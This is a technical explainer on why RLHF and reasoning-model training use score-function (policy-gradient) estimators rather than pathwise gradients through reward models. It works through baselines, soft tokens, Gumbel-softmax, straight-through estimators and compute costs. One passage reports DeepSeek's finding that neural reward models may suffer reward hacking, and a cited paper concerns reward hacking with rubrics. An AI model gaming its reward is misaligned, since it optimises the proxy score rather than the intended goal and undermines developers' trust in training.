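# Why language models are trained with score-function gradients instead of pathwise reward gradients

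## Training a language model on a reward: the two kinds of gradient

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small unit at a time. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of existing text, then usually train it again on a reward. In this second stage, the model writes a response, a person or program scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave this stage the form that much subsequent work copied under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

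In RLHF, the model that scores responses is a neural network, so it is differentiable. In principle, one could compute how the score changes with each part of a response and backpropagate that gradient to the weights of the language model that wrote it. Hardly anyone trains language models this way. In 2023, DeltaIV, a user of AI Stack Exchange, asked why people use a reinforcement-learning algorithm when the reward is differentiable and quick to evaluate, so plain gradient descent should be enough. The answer depends on a difference between two ways of estimating a gradient.

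### Tokens, rewards and the objective

A *token* is one unit of text from a fixed vocabulary, typically a word or a piece of one. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At its input the network represents each token by a vector, the token's *embedding*, which in that model was 1,280 numbers long. (Looking up an embedding amounts to multiplying a table of embeddings by a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else.) At its output the network produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_V$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

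$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A random draw with these probabilities picks the next token. The program appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network and draws again, until the draw produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

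where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Researchers call the model, seen as this probability distribution over responses, a *policy*. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here each token is an action and the vocabulary is the list of available actions, a correspondence that *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) sets out formally.

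The *reward model* is a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of the same text, asked them to pick the best, and trained the network to score the chosen one above the rest. They used about 5,000 such choices for style tasks and 60,000 for summarising. More commonly, people choose between two responses, and the reward model is trained using the Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model with one linear layer added, so it too takes in tokens through an embedding table.

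Some rewards involve no network. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer directly, which gives a *verifiable reward*. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), a study of systems of cooperating language models, the reward for code is 1 if it passes the task's unit tests and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the source of the reward $r(x,y)$, the standard objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

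$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward over responses drawn from the policy (and over prompts, which the notation leaves out). The second is the *KL penalty*, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the same responses. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before reward training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Lambert reports in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many developers switch this penalty off when they train reasoning models on verifiable rewards.

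### The score-function gradient

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. This sum runs over every possible response, which is too many terms to compute. The continuations in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues were only 24 tokens long, and there are around $10^{113}$ possible continuations of that length. Training therefore has to estimate the gradient of the sum from a handful of samples.

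The derivative of a logarithm supplies one. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by drawing a few responses, scoring them, and averaging $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$. This is the *score-function gradient*. ("Score" here is the statistician's term for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, not the reward model's score.) *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the log-derivative trick. Reinforcement-learning researchers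 mostly call it "policy gradient" or REINFORCE. Williams gave the name REINFORCE to a family of such rules for networks with random units in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to several groups in the 1960s, including one working on nuclear reactor design.

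The calculation takes little compute for a language model. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ splits into one term per token, and each term is the gradient that ordinary training on text already uses to make a given next token more likely. Lambert's code for it is three lines long. It adds up the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, multiplies the sum by a number that measures how good the response was, and backpropagates. The update makes the response more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

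The estimator uses $r$ only as a multiplier, so it doesn't need the derivative of $r$. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that the estimator therefore still works when the reward is discontinuous or the sample is discrete. The reward can come from a unit test, a neural network or a person giving marks out of ten.

Every step of the derivation is an equality, so the estimator is also *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true gradient. In general, the only step that can fail is moving the derivative inside the sum. Mohamed and colleagues show it failing for a uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$, where the true gradient of the mean is $1/2$ but the score-function formula gives $-1/2$. It fails because changing $\theta$ makes new outcomes possible. A softmax already gives every token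 some probability, so language models don't have this problem.

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy, and these are. Suppose every response to some prompt earns between 8 and 10. Then the formula pushes up the probability of whatever the model happened to write, good or bad, and the useful information sits in small differences between large pushes. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average estimate alone, because probabilities always sum to 1:

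$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

With a baseline of 9, responses that earn 8 become less likely and responses that earn 10 become more likely, which is much closer to what one wants from a single sample. The baseline is usually the average reward. Lambert explains that one can draw several responses to the same prompt and set each response's baseline to the mean reward of the others. This leaves out the response's own reward because $b$ must not depend on the sample it corrects. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that DeltaIV asked about, is also a score-function method, but it instead trains an extra network to predict the reward and limits how far one batch of samples can shift the policy.

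### An example with three tokens

An example small enough to solve exactly shows the noise. The vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the response is a single token. The logits are equal, so each token has probability 1/3. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5, and there is no KL penalty.

The average reward is $J = 0.5$. Differentiating the softmax gives $\partial J/\partial z_i = p_i\,(r_i - J)$, so the exact gradient on the three logits is

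$$\left(\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12,\; -\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12,\; \tfrac13 \cdot 0\right) = \left(\tfrac16,\, -\tfrac16,\, 0\right).$$

Training should raise A, lower B by as much, and leave C alone. For the score-function estimate one needs $\nabla \log p_i$, which for a softmax is the one-hot vector of the sampled token minus the vector of probabilities. If the draw gives A, that is $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$. Multiplying by the reward gives one estimate for each possible draw:

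| Sampled token | Reward | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (1/3, −1/6, −1/6) |
| B | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1/6, −1/3, 1/6) |
| C | 0.5 | (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average of the three | | (1/6, −1/6, 0) | (1/6, −1/6, 0) |

Both columns average to the exact gradient, though no single row equals it. Without a baseline, a draw of B (the worst token) gives a zero gradient, and a draw of C raises C's logit, which the exact gradient leaves unchanged. The baseline fixes both problems and cuts the variance of the estimate, summed over the three logits, from 2/9 to 1/18.

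### The pathwise gradient

Now let the output be a number instead of a token. A policy draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward is some smooth function $r(x)$. One can produce the same draw in two steps: first draw noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, which does not depend on the policy, then set

$$x = \mu + \sigma\epsilon.$$

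With $\epsilon$ held fixed, $x$ is an ordinary differentiable function of the policy's parameters. Raise $\mu$ by a small amount and $x$ rises by the same amount, so $dx/d\mu = 1$. The chain rule then gives the effect on the reward, $r'(x) \cdot 1$, and averaging over the noise gives the gradient of the expected reward. In general, for any output $x = g(\epsilon, \theta)$ that varies smoothly with $\theta$,

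$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla_x r(x)\, \nabla_\theta g(\epsilon,\theta)\big].$$

This is called the *pathwise gradient* because the derivative follows the path from the parameters through the sample to the reward. Many machine-learning papers call it the reparameterisation trick.

The pathwise gradient uses more information than the score-function gradient. Take $r(x) = x^2$ with $\mu = \sigma = 1$. The true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 2. The pathwise estimate from one draw is $2x$, and the score-function estimate is $x^2(x - 1)$. Both average to the true gradient, but the pathwise estimate has a variance of 4, while the score-function estimate has a variance of 30, or 18 after subtracting the average reward as a baseline. Mohamed and colleagues plotted this comparison for a family of quadratics, and the score-function estimate generally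 had the highest variance. They also cite a bound on the variance of the pathwise estimate that depends on the reward function's maximum steepness, not on the number of parameters, which makes the estimate attractive for training models with billions of weights.

However, in the same paper's experiments, the pathwise estimate could become noisier than the score-function estimate when the reward function was sharply peaked or oscillated quickly, because it relies on local slopes, which were then large and erratic. If the reward is a step function, the pathwise method fails completely. The slope is zero wherever it exists, so the estimated gradient is always zero and gives the optimiser no direction in which to improve.

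### What goes wrong at a sampled token

We can also write sampling a token as a fixed rule applied to random noise. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the three probabilities from the example, so that A covers 0 to 1/3, B covers 1/3 to 2/3, and C covers the rest. We then draw $u$ uniformly from the interval and choose the token whose segment contains it. If $u = 0.5$, the token is B.

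Raising A's logit by 0.01 moves the two borders from 0.3333 to about 0.3356 and from 0.6667 to about 0.6678. The draw $u = 0.5$ still lands on B and earns 0, so the derivative of its reward is zero. The same holds for every $u$ that is not on a border, where the chosen token changes abruptly and no derivative exists. Averaging over $u$ therefore gives a pathwise gradient of zero, but the true gradient on A's logit is 1/6.

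The missing 1/6 comes entirely from the jumps. About 0.22% of draws switch from B to A and gain 1, while about 0.11% switch from C to B and lose 0.5. The expected reward therefore rises by about 0.00167, which is 0.01 times 1/6. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (2022) turns this kind of calculation into a method. For a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and has just given 0, raising that probability by a tiny $\varepsilon$ flips the result with probability $2.5\varepsilon$. One can build correct derivatives from such flip probabilities, but this requires the reward's value at the outcome after the jump and still doesn't use the reward's slope.

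Backpropagation can compute the reward model's gradient at the sampled token B, which gives how the reward would change if B's embedding moved slightly in any direction. But a small change in the logits does not produce a small change in the embedding that the reward model receives, so the chain rule multiplies this gradient by zero. Passing the gradient back to the logits requires replacing that zero with something else. The best-known method is the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the sampled token with a smooth, noisy mixture of tokens.

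### Three distinctions

Three separate questions are at work here, and writers often treat them as one. Is the output discrete or continuous? Is the reward differentiable, or a black box that returns only values? And which gradient does the training use, score-function or pathwise? The answers to the first two limit the choice in the third:

| | Differentiable reward | Black-box reward |
|---|---|---|
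| **Continuous output** | Either gradient (a normal distribution and a smooth reward) | Score-function |
| **Discrete output** | Score-function, or pathwise through a smooth substitute for the tokens (a language model and a reward model) | Score-function (a language model and unit tests) |

The score-function gradient is available in every cell of the table. DeltaIV's question belongs in the lower-left cell, where the reward has a gradient but that gradient can't pass through the sampling step.

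Published explanations are often less precise than this. The expected reward is differentiable because it is a finite sum of smooth probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, and its gradient was easy to write down in the three-token example. Yet Rafailov and colleagues write that because language is discrete "this objective is not differentiable". It is the sampled token that has no useful derivative with respect to the logits. *NeuroMAS* says more carefully that one cannot differentiate the reward through the sampled tokens. Its coding tasks present a second obstacle, since a pass-or-fail test would provide no useful gradient even if the output were continuous.

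A user called Enigman replied to DeltaIV with the correct reason, that the text is a discrete variable, but the reply also contains another mix-up. Enigman first argues that differentiating through the reward makes no sense because the reward belongs to the environment and stays fixed. The reward model's weights do stay fixed, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, makes the same assumption when it sets up the objective. But a network with fixed weights can still be differentiated with respect to its *input*, which is all that a pathwise gradient requires.

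Unlike the reward, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the KL penalty contains $\theta$ itself, so by the product rule the penalty's gradient has two parts. One comes from the changing probabilities of the samples, and the other from differentiating the log-ratio while the text stays the same. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the second part pathwise, and so does *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), although no derivative passes through a token. Differentiating the plain log-ratio on fixed text gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero for the same reason that baselines are harmless, so the whole gradient of the penalty lies in the score-function part. Ziegler and colleagues correctly subtracted $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward before applying the policy gradient. Putting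 the plain log-ratio into the loss and backpropagating through it adds noise but no penalty. Tang and Munos found a number of open-source projects and papers that backpropagate through KL estimates in this way. Many of those use a different estimate, which does restrain the policy when differentiated, but by penalising the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. When Tang and Munos tried the plain version on a small problem where the only goal was to move the policy closer to a reference, the policy drifted further away.

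## Obstacles to a pathwise reward gradient in text

The usual answer to DeltaIV's question is that tokens are discrete. That rules out an exact pathwise gradient, but smooth substitutes for discrete tokens have existed for years, and most developers still don't use them. Four other obstacles help explain why. Many rewards have no derivative, which, like the discreteness of tokens, is an obstacle in principle. The need for a shared vocabulary and the computation required to backpropagate through a long generation are practical obstacles. Finally, networks trained on real tokens may handle mixtures of tokens badly, which is partly an obstacle in principle and partly a practical one.

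### The sampled token has no useful derivative

No amount of computing power will change the zero derivative at a sampled token. What one can do is differentiate something else. The simplest substitute is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

This is a *soft token*. It varies smoothly with the logits, so the chain rule applies. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) used soft tokens to train translation models directly on BERTScore, a neural measure of how close a translation is to a reference. In the three-token example, the reward model would receive the average of the three embeddings, which is not the embedding of any of the three tokens.

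The resulting gradient is correct for the reward of the mixture, but generally biased for the reward of the text the model writes. *DTO* (Girard and Piccardi, 2026), a study of rewriting story endings, calls its soft-token method unbiased, which is true only for the reward of the mixture.

### The reward model must share the generator's vocabulary

A soft token for the reward model is an average of the rows of its embedding table, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The two models must therefore number their tokens the same way, so that entry 500 of the probabilities and row 500 of the table stand for the same token. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) meets this condition by building both models from Qwen3-4B. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs Qwen policies with a Qwen-family reward model and Llama policies with a Llama-family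 one.

If the vocabularies differ, reordering the rows is not enough. The generator might have a single token for "unhappiness" where the reward model needs three, while both have a single token for "joy". A mixture of the two words would then fill one position in the generator's output but have no definite length in the reward model's input. Girard and Piccardi note that simple heuristics can align two vocabularies, but any such mapping is a further approximation. Score-function training avoids the problem because the reward model receives ordinary text and tokenizes it with its own vocabulary.

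Overcoming this obstacle often takes no extra work, because a reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model. It becomes serious when a developer wants to use someone else's model as the judge. For example, *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on scores from Google's gemini-3-flash-preview, at a total judging cost of about $12 for 50 training steps. Google doesn't release that model's weights, so its customers can't multiply by its embedding table or pass a gradient back through it.

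### Many rewards have no derivative

Other rewards besides unit tests would also give no gradient even if text were continuous. BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures of translation and summary quality, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward of 100 for a correct final answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the requested format, and 0 for anything else. Rewards like these are flat except where they jump. A human rating is a single number, with no information about how it would change if the text were slightly different.

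The only way around this is to replace the reward with a smooth approximation, as RLHF does with its reward model. But the optimiser then increases the approximation's score, which may not increase the original reward.

Judge models are a less obvious case. A developer prompts a language model with a response and a criterion, and the model generates a verdict. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of the reward, in which a criterion of weight $w$ earns $w$ if the judge's sampled token is "True" and 0 if it is "False". The judge network is differentiable, but the verdict is a sampled token, so sampling blocks the gradient inside the reward as it does in the policy.

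A one-word verdict can easily be made differentiable by using the probability of "True" instead of the sampled word. Zhang and colleagues do something similar. They backpropagate the log-probability of the verdict to the embeddings of the response, but they use the result only to divide the reward among the response's tokens, and then train with a score-function method. This fix no longer works when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the verdict then depends on hundreds of sampled tokens. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares several reward models that reason in this way, and its own judge can also run up to three programs before it decides, none of which a derivative can pass through.

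Rewards without a usable derivative are now standard in training models to reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training after pretraining that starts with imitation of good responses, moves to preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's report, in which the developers say they found that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

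Where no rule can check an answer, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if a judge finds that the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and a negative weight marks a fault. Suppose the weights are 3, 1 and −1. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns $(3+0+1)/5 = 0.8$. The reward moves only in jumps, as it does with unit tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mixes the two types within one rubric, so that a fixed function checks some criteria and a language model judges the rest.

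Differentiable reward models are still used. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues used two from the Skywork series to train models on general instructions. The lack of a derivative therefore can't be the reason for choosing a score-function method for that kind of training.

### The gradient must go back through every generation step

A language model's output at one step is part of its input at the next. If the outputs are soft tokens, the reward's gradient has to pass back through every step in order, from the last token to the first. A score-function update avoids this because it treats the finished text as fixed and needs only the log-probability of each token, which a transformer can compute for all tokens in one parallel pass.

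A rough calculation for one response of 1,000 tokens shows the difference. Suppose the policy has 8 billion weights in 16-bit precision (16 GB), in 32 layers of width 4,096, and the reward model is the same size. Suppose also that the GPU reads 2 TB per second from its memory and sustains 150 trillion operations per second. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of each layer, the *activations*. If these take 34 bytes per unit of width in each layer, they total $32 \times 4{,}096 \times 34$ bytes, or about 4.5 MB, per token. Ordinary generation keeps only the vectors needed to process later tokens (the "keys and values"), which take about 0.13 MB per token.

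To generate each token, the GPU must read all 16 GB of weights, which takes 8 milliseconds, so either method needs 8 seconds to generate the response. The score-function update then processes all the tokens in parallel. It uses about six operations per weight per token, or $4.8 \times 10^{13}$ in total, which takes 0.3 seconds. The pathwise gradient has to be computed backward one token at a time, and the GPU must read the weights again at each step, so this takes at least another 8 seconds.

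| One response of 1,000 tokens | Score-function | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|
| Memory held during generation | 0.13 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Peak memory for activations | 4.5 GB | Up to 9 GB, with the reward model's |
| Time to generate | 8 s | 8 s |
| Time to compute the gradient | 0.3 s | At least 8 s |

(The table leaves out the prompt, the weights themselves, the optimiser's memory and the reward model's own running time, which is a fraction of a second.)

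In total, the pathwise method takes about twice as long. Nel measured the same ratio on much shorter responses of up to 64 tokens, with a batch size of 1 on one A100 GPU. 250 training steps took about two hours with relaxed tokens and one hour with REINFORCE. Nel attributes the extra memory to storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and saves space by keeping only the 256 most likely tokens at each step. Under the assumptions above, though, those probabilities take up a small part of the memory. With a vocabulary of 128,000, one copy of them for the whole response takes 0.26 GB.

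Batching widens the gap. Reading the weights takes the same time for one response as for many, so an inference program can generate 64 responses in little more time than one. Their keys and values take up about 8 GB, while the activations of 64 pathwise responses would take up about 290 GB, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. A program can discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, as Nel's does, but this adds another sequential pass through the tokens.

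Longer answers require more memory for activations. Lambert puts the answers of reasoning models at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, which means 45 to 450 GB of activations for a single response. A score-function update produces as many activations, but it has the whole text at once, so it can recompute them one layer at a time and store only about 0.26 MB per token. Butt and colleagues report that backpropagating through every step limited an earlier model, which reasoned in continuous vectors, to six steps.

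Because a score-function update needs only the finished text and its reward, developers can also generate text and train the model with different software on different machines. In the common arrangement Lambert describes, some GPUs generate text with a fast inference program such as vLLM and others compute the updates. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, treats generation and training as separate workloads. Kim, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also run the model that checks answers on separate machines, and send only its verdicts to the trainer.

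Because of this separation, the trainer must keep sending new weights to the inference program, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats that transfer as a separate engineering problem. The two programs also compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Lambert explains that trainers correct for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2.

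With soft tokens, generation has to run inside the training program, which must record every step or be able to repeat it. The straight-through estimator uses the sampled token in the forward pass and the mixture's derivative in the backward pass. It could in principle use text generated by an inference program, but its backward pass would still have to go through the tokens one at a time.

Researchers have avoided this computation by removing each prediction's dependence on the model's earlier outputs. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues fed their translation model the words of a human reference translation instead of its own previous outputs, so that it could process all positions in parallel. This method requires a reference translation, and it trains the model on predictions that follow the reference's words instead of the model's own.

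Hu and colleagues cut the chain differently, by holding a sampled response fixed and running one backward pass through the reward model. For each token, this estimates whether making that token more likely would raise the reward, ignoring any effect on later tokens. They use the estimates only as weights in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a score-function method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Tokens whose updates should help more get a larger share of the response's total update.

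The weighting added only 5.7% to 9.1% to GPU time. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, the win rate of a Qwen3-14B base model rose from 37.4% with plain GRPO to 49.6% with the weighting. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the win rate fell to 32.6%, so the reward model's gradient contains useful information about individual tokens. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, however, the gain was less than one percentage point, within the variation between training runs.

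### Neither network has trained on mixtures

A soft token usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, where neither the generator nor the reward model has been trained. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues warned that a mixture of many likely words may have no clear interpretation. Girard and Piccardi argue that a mixture will capture the meaning of the probabilities behind it because the embedding space is continuous. This is plausible when nearly all the probability is on one token or a few synonyms, but much less plausible for an even mixture of "yes" and "no".

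Wu and colleagues, cited by Butt and colleagues, found that language models given soft tokens rely mostly on the most probable token in each mixture and ignore the rest. If so, most of what a soft token contains barely affects the generator's later steps. A model trained on mixtures must also write real tokens once deployed, and Nel lists this mismatch between training and use as a limitation.

One remedy is to make the mixtures nearly discrete, which Jauregi Unanue and colleagues tried in two ways. The Gumbel-softmax, set to a low temperature, gave the best results in most of their comparisons. Sparsemax, a function that sets many of the probabilities to exactly zero, generally did no better than ordinary mixtures. They suggest that the Gumbel-softmax may have helped because its random noise led the model to try other words, so the experiment is weak evidence that mixing itself was the problem.

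Developers can overcome this obstacle in the generator by training it to work with soft tokens, and the main difficulty is the compute this takes. The reward model is harder to fix. It is trained on human choices between responses, and people can't read mixtures of embeddings, so they can't judge which of two is better. The reward model's score for a mixture is always an extrapolation from real text, with no human judgement to check it against.

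## Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients, from one token to long sequences

A plain soft token does not depend on which token the policy would have drawn, whereas the Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator both keep the random draw. Researchers developed both methods on small networks with discrete internal units, and much of the evidence about them still comes from such networks.

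### Sampling by adding noise

Cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into segments is one way to write sampling as a fixed rule applied to random noise. The *Gumbel-max trick* is another:

1. For each token $i$, draw $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$.
2. Add $g_i$ to the token's logit $z_i$.
3. Pick the token with the largest sum.

The double logarithm gives the $g_i$ a Gumbel distribution, which makes the token with the largest $z_i + g_i$ a sample from the softmax. This token is also the one with the smallest $-\log u_i / e^{z_i}$. Since $-\log u_i$ is an exponential waiting time with rate 1, dividing it by $e^{z_i}$ gives a waiting time with rate $e^{z_i}$. The probability that token $i$ has the shortest waiting time is its share of the total rate, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is its softmax probability.

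In the three-token example the logits are equal, so the token with the largest noise is chosen. If $u = (0.5, 0.8, 0.3)$, the noise is $(0.37, 1.50, -0.19)$ and the token is B. Raising A's logit by 0.01 doesn't change the token, so the derivative is still zero. But the abrupt step is now an argmax, which has a standard smooth substitute.

### The Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, independently replaced step 3 with a softmax:

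$$y_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

The result is a mixture of tokens, with a *temperature* $\tau$ that sets how close it comes to a single token. The program feeds the mixture to the reward model as a soft token and backpropagates as usual. In a blog post, *Tutorial* (2016), Jang gives the sampling step as one line of code. The draw above produces these mixtures:

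| Temperature | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 | less than 0.000001 |

A low temperature looks like the obvious choice, since the reward model then receives something very close to a real token. The cost appears in the gradient. Take just two tokens, with equal logits and rewards of 1 and 0, and let the reward of a mixture be the first token's share of it. Raising the first token's logit should increase the expected reward at a rate of 1/4. The Gumbel-softmax estimates of that rate behave as follows:

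| Temperature | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 4.1 |

(A score-function estimate has an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625. With a baseline of 0.5, its variance is zero.)

The derivative of the first token's share $y$ with respect to its logit is $y(1-y)/\tau$. At a low temperature, $y is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the derivative is almost zero. But when the two noisy logits nearly tie, $y$ is near 1/2 and the derivative rises to about $1/(4\tau)$, or 25 at a temperature of 0.01. As the temperature falls, near-ties become rarer at the same rate as their derivatives grow, so the average derivative approaches a finite limit while its variance grows like $1/\tau$.

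Near a tie between two tokens, the mixture can fall anywhere between them, so averaging over the noise integrates the reward's slope along the path from one token to the other. That integral is the difference between the two tokens' real rewards. As the temperature falls to zero, the gradient estimate's bias therefore vanishes for any smooth reward, but its variance grows without limit.

High temperatures cause a less obvious problem, because a mixture is a list of real numbers and can carry much more information than a choice among $n$ tokens. Maddison and colleagues warn that a network may learn to use that extra capacity, then perform badly once real choices replace the mixtures. They suggest, as a conservative guideline, a temperature below $1/(n-1)$, which guarantees that the mixtures don't cluster around a point in the interior. For GPT-2's vocabulary this limit is about 0.00002, and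 at that temperature the variance in the two-token example would be about 2,100.

In practice people compromise on the temperature. Jang and colleagues started one set of experiments at a high temperature and lowered it to no less than 0.5, and used a fixed temperature of 1 in another.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator is cruder. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed backpropagating through a hard on-off threshold as if it were the identity function. For tokens, the procedure is:

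1. Draw a token from the softmax probabilities $p$ and pass its one-hot vector to the reward model.
2. Backpropagate the reward to that vector. This gives a slope $v_i$ for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Pretend that the one-hot vector was $p$, and give logit $i$ the gradient $p_i\big(v_i - \sum_j p_j v_j\big)$.

The reward model receives only real tokens, which removes the mismatch in the forward pass. Jang and colleagues also proposed a combined version, the *straight-through Gumbel-softmax*, which passes on the winning token and uses the derivative of the Gumbel-softmax mixture in step 3.

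Bengio and colleagues describe the estimator as clearly biased, but it gave the lowest test error of the methods they tried on a network that classified handwritten digits and used 2,000 binary units to switch parts of itself on and off. Its test error was 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased score-function estimator.

### Where the bias comes from

Step 2 uses the reward's slope at a real token. A reward model's scores on real text determine its values at the real tokens but not its slopes there, because infinitely many smooth functions with different slopes pass through the same points.

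To see how badly this can go, give the three-token example a reward that is defined for mixtures too:

$$f(y) = y_1 + 0.5\,y_3 + 9\,y_1 y_2$$

Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the shares of A, B and C. The last term is zero for every one-hot vector, so the real tokens still earn 1, 0 and 0.5. No test on real text could detect that term. The straight-through gradients are:

| Sampled token | Slopes of $f$ there | Straight-through gradient |
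|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 9, 0.5) | (−5/6, 11/6, −1) |
| B | (10, 0, 0.5) | (13/6, −7/6, −1) |
| C | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1/6, −1/6, 0) |
| Average | | (1/2, 1/6, −2/3) |

The exact gradient is (1/6, −1/6, 0). The straight-through estimator raises B, the worst token, and lowers C, which should not change.

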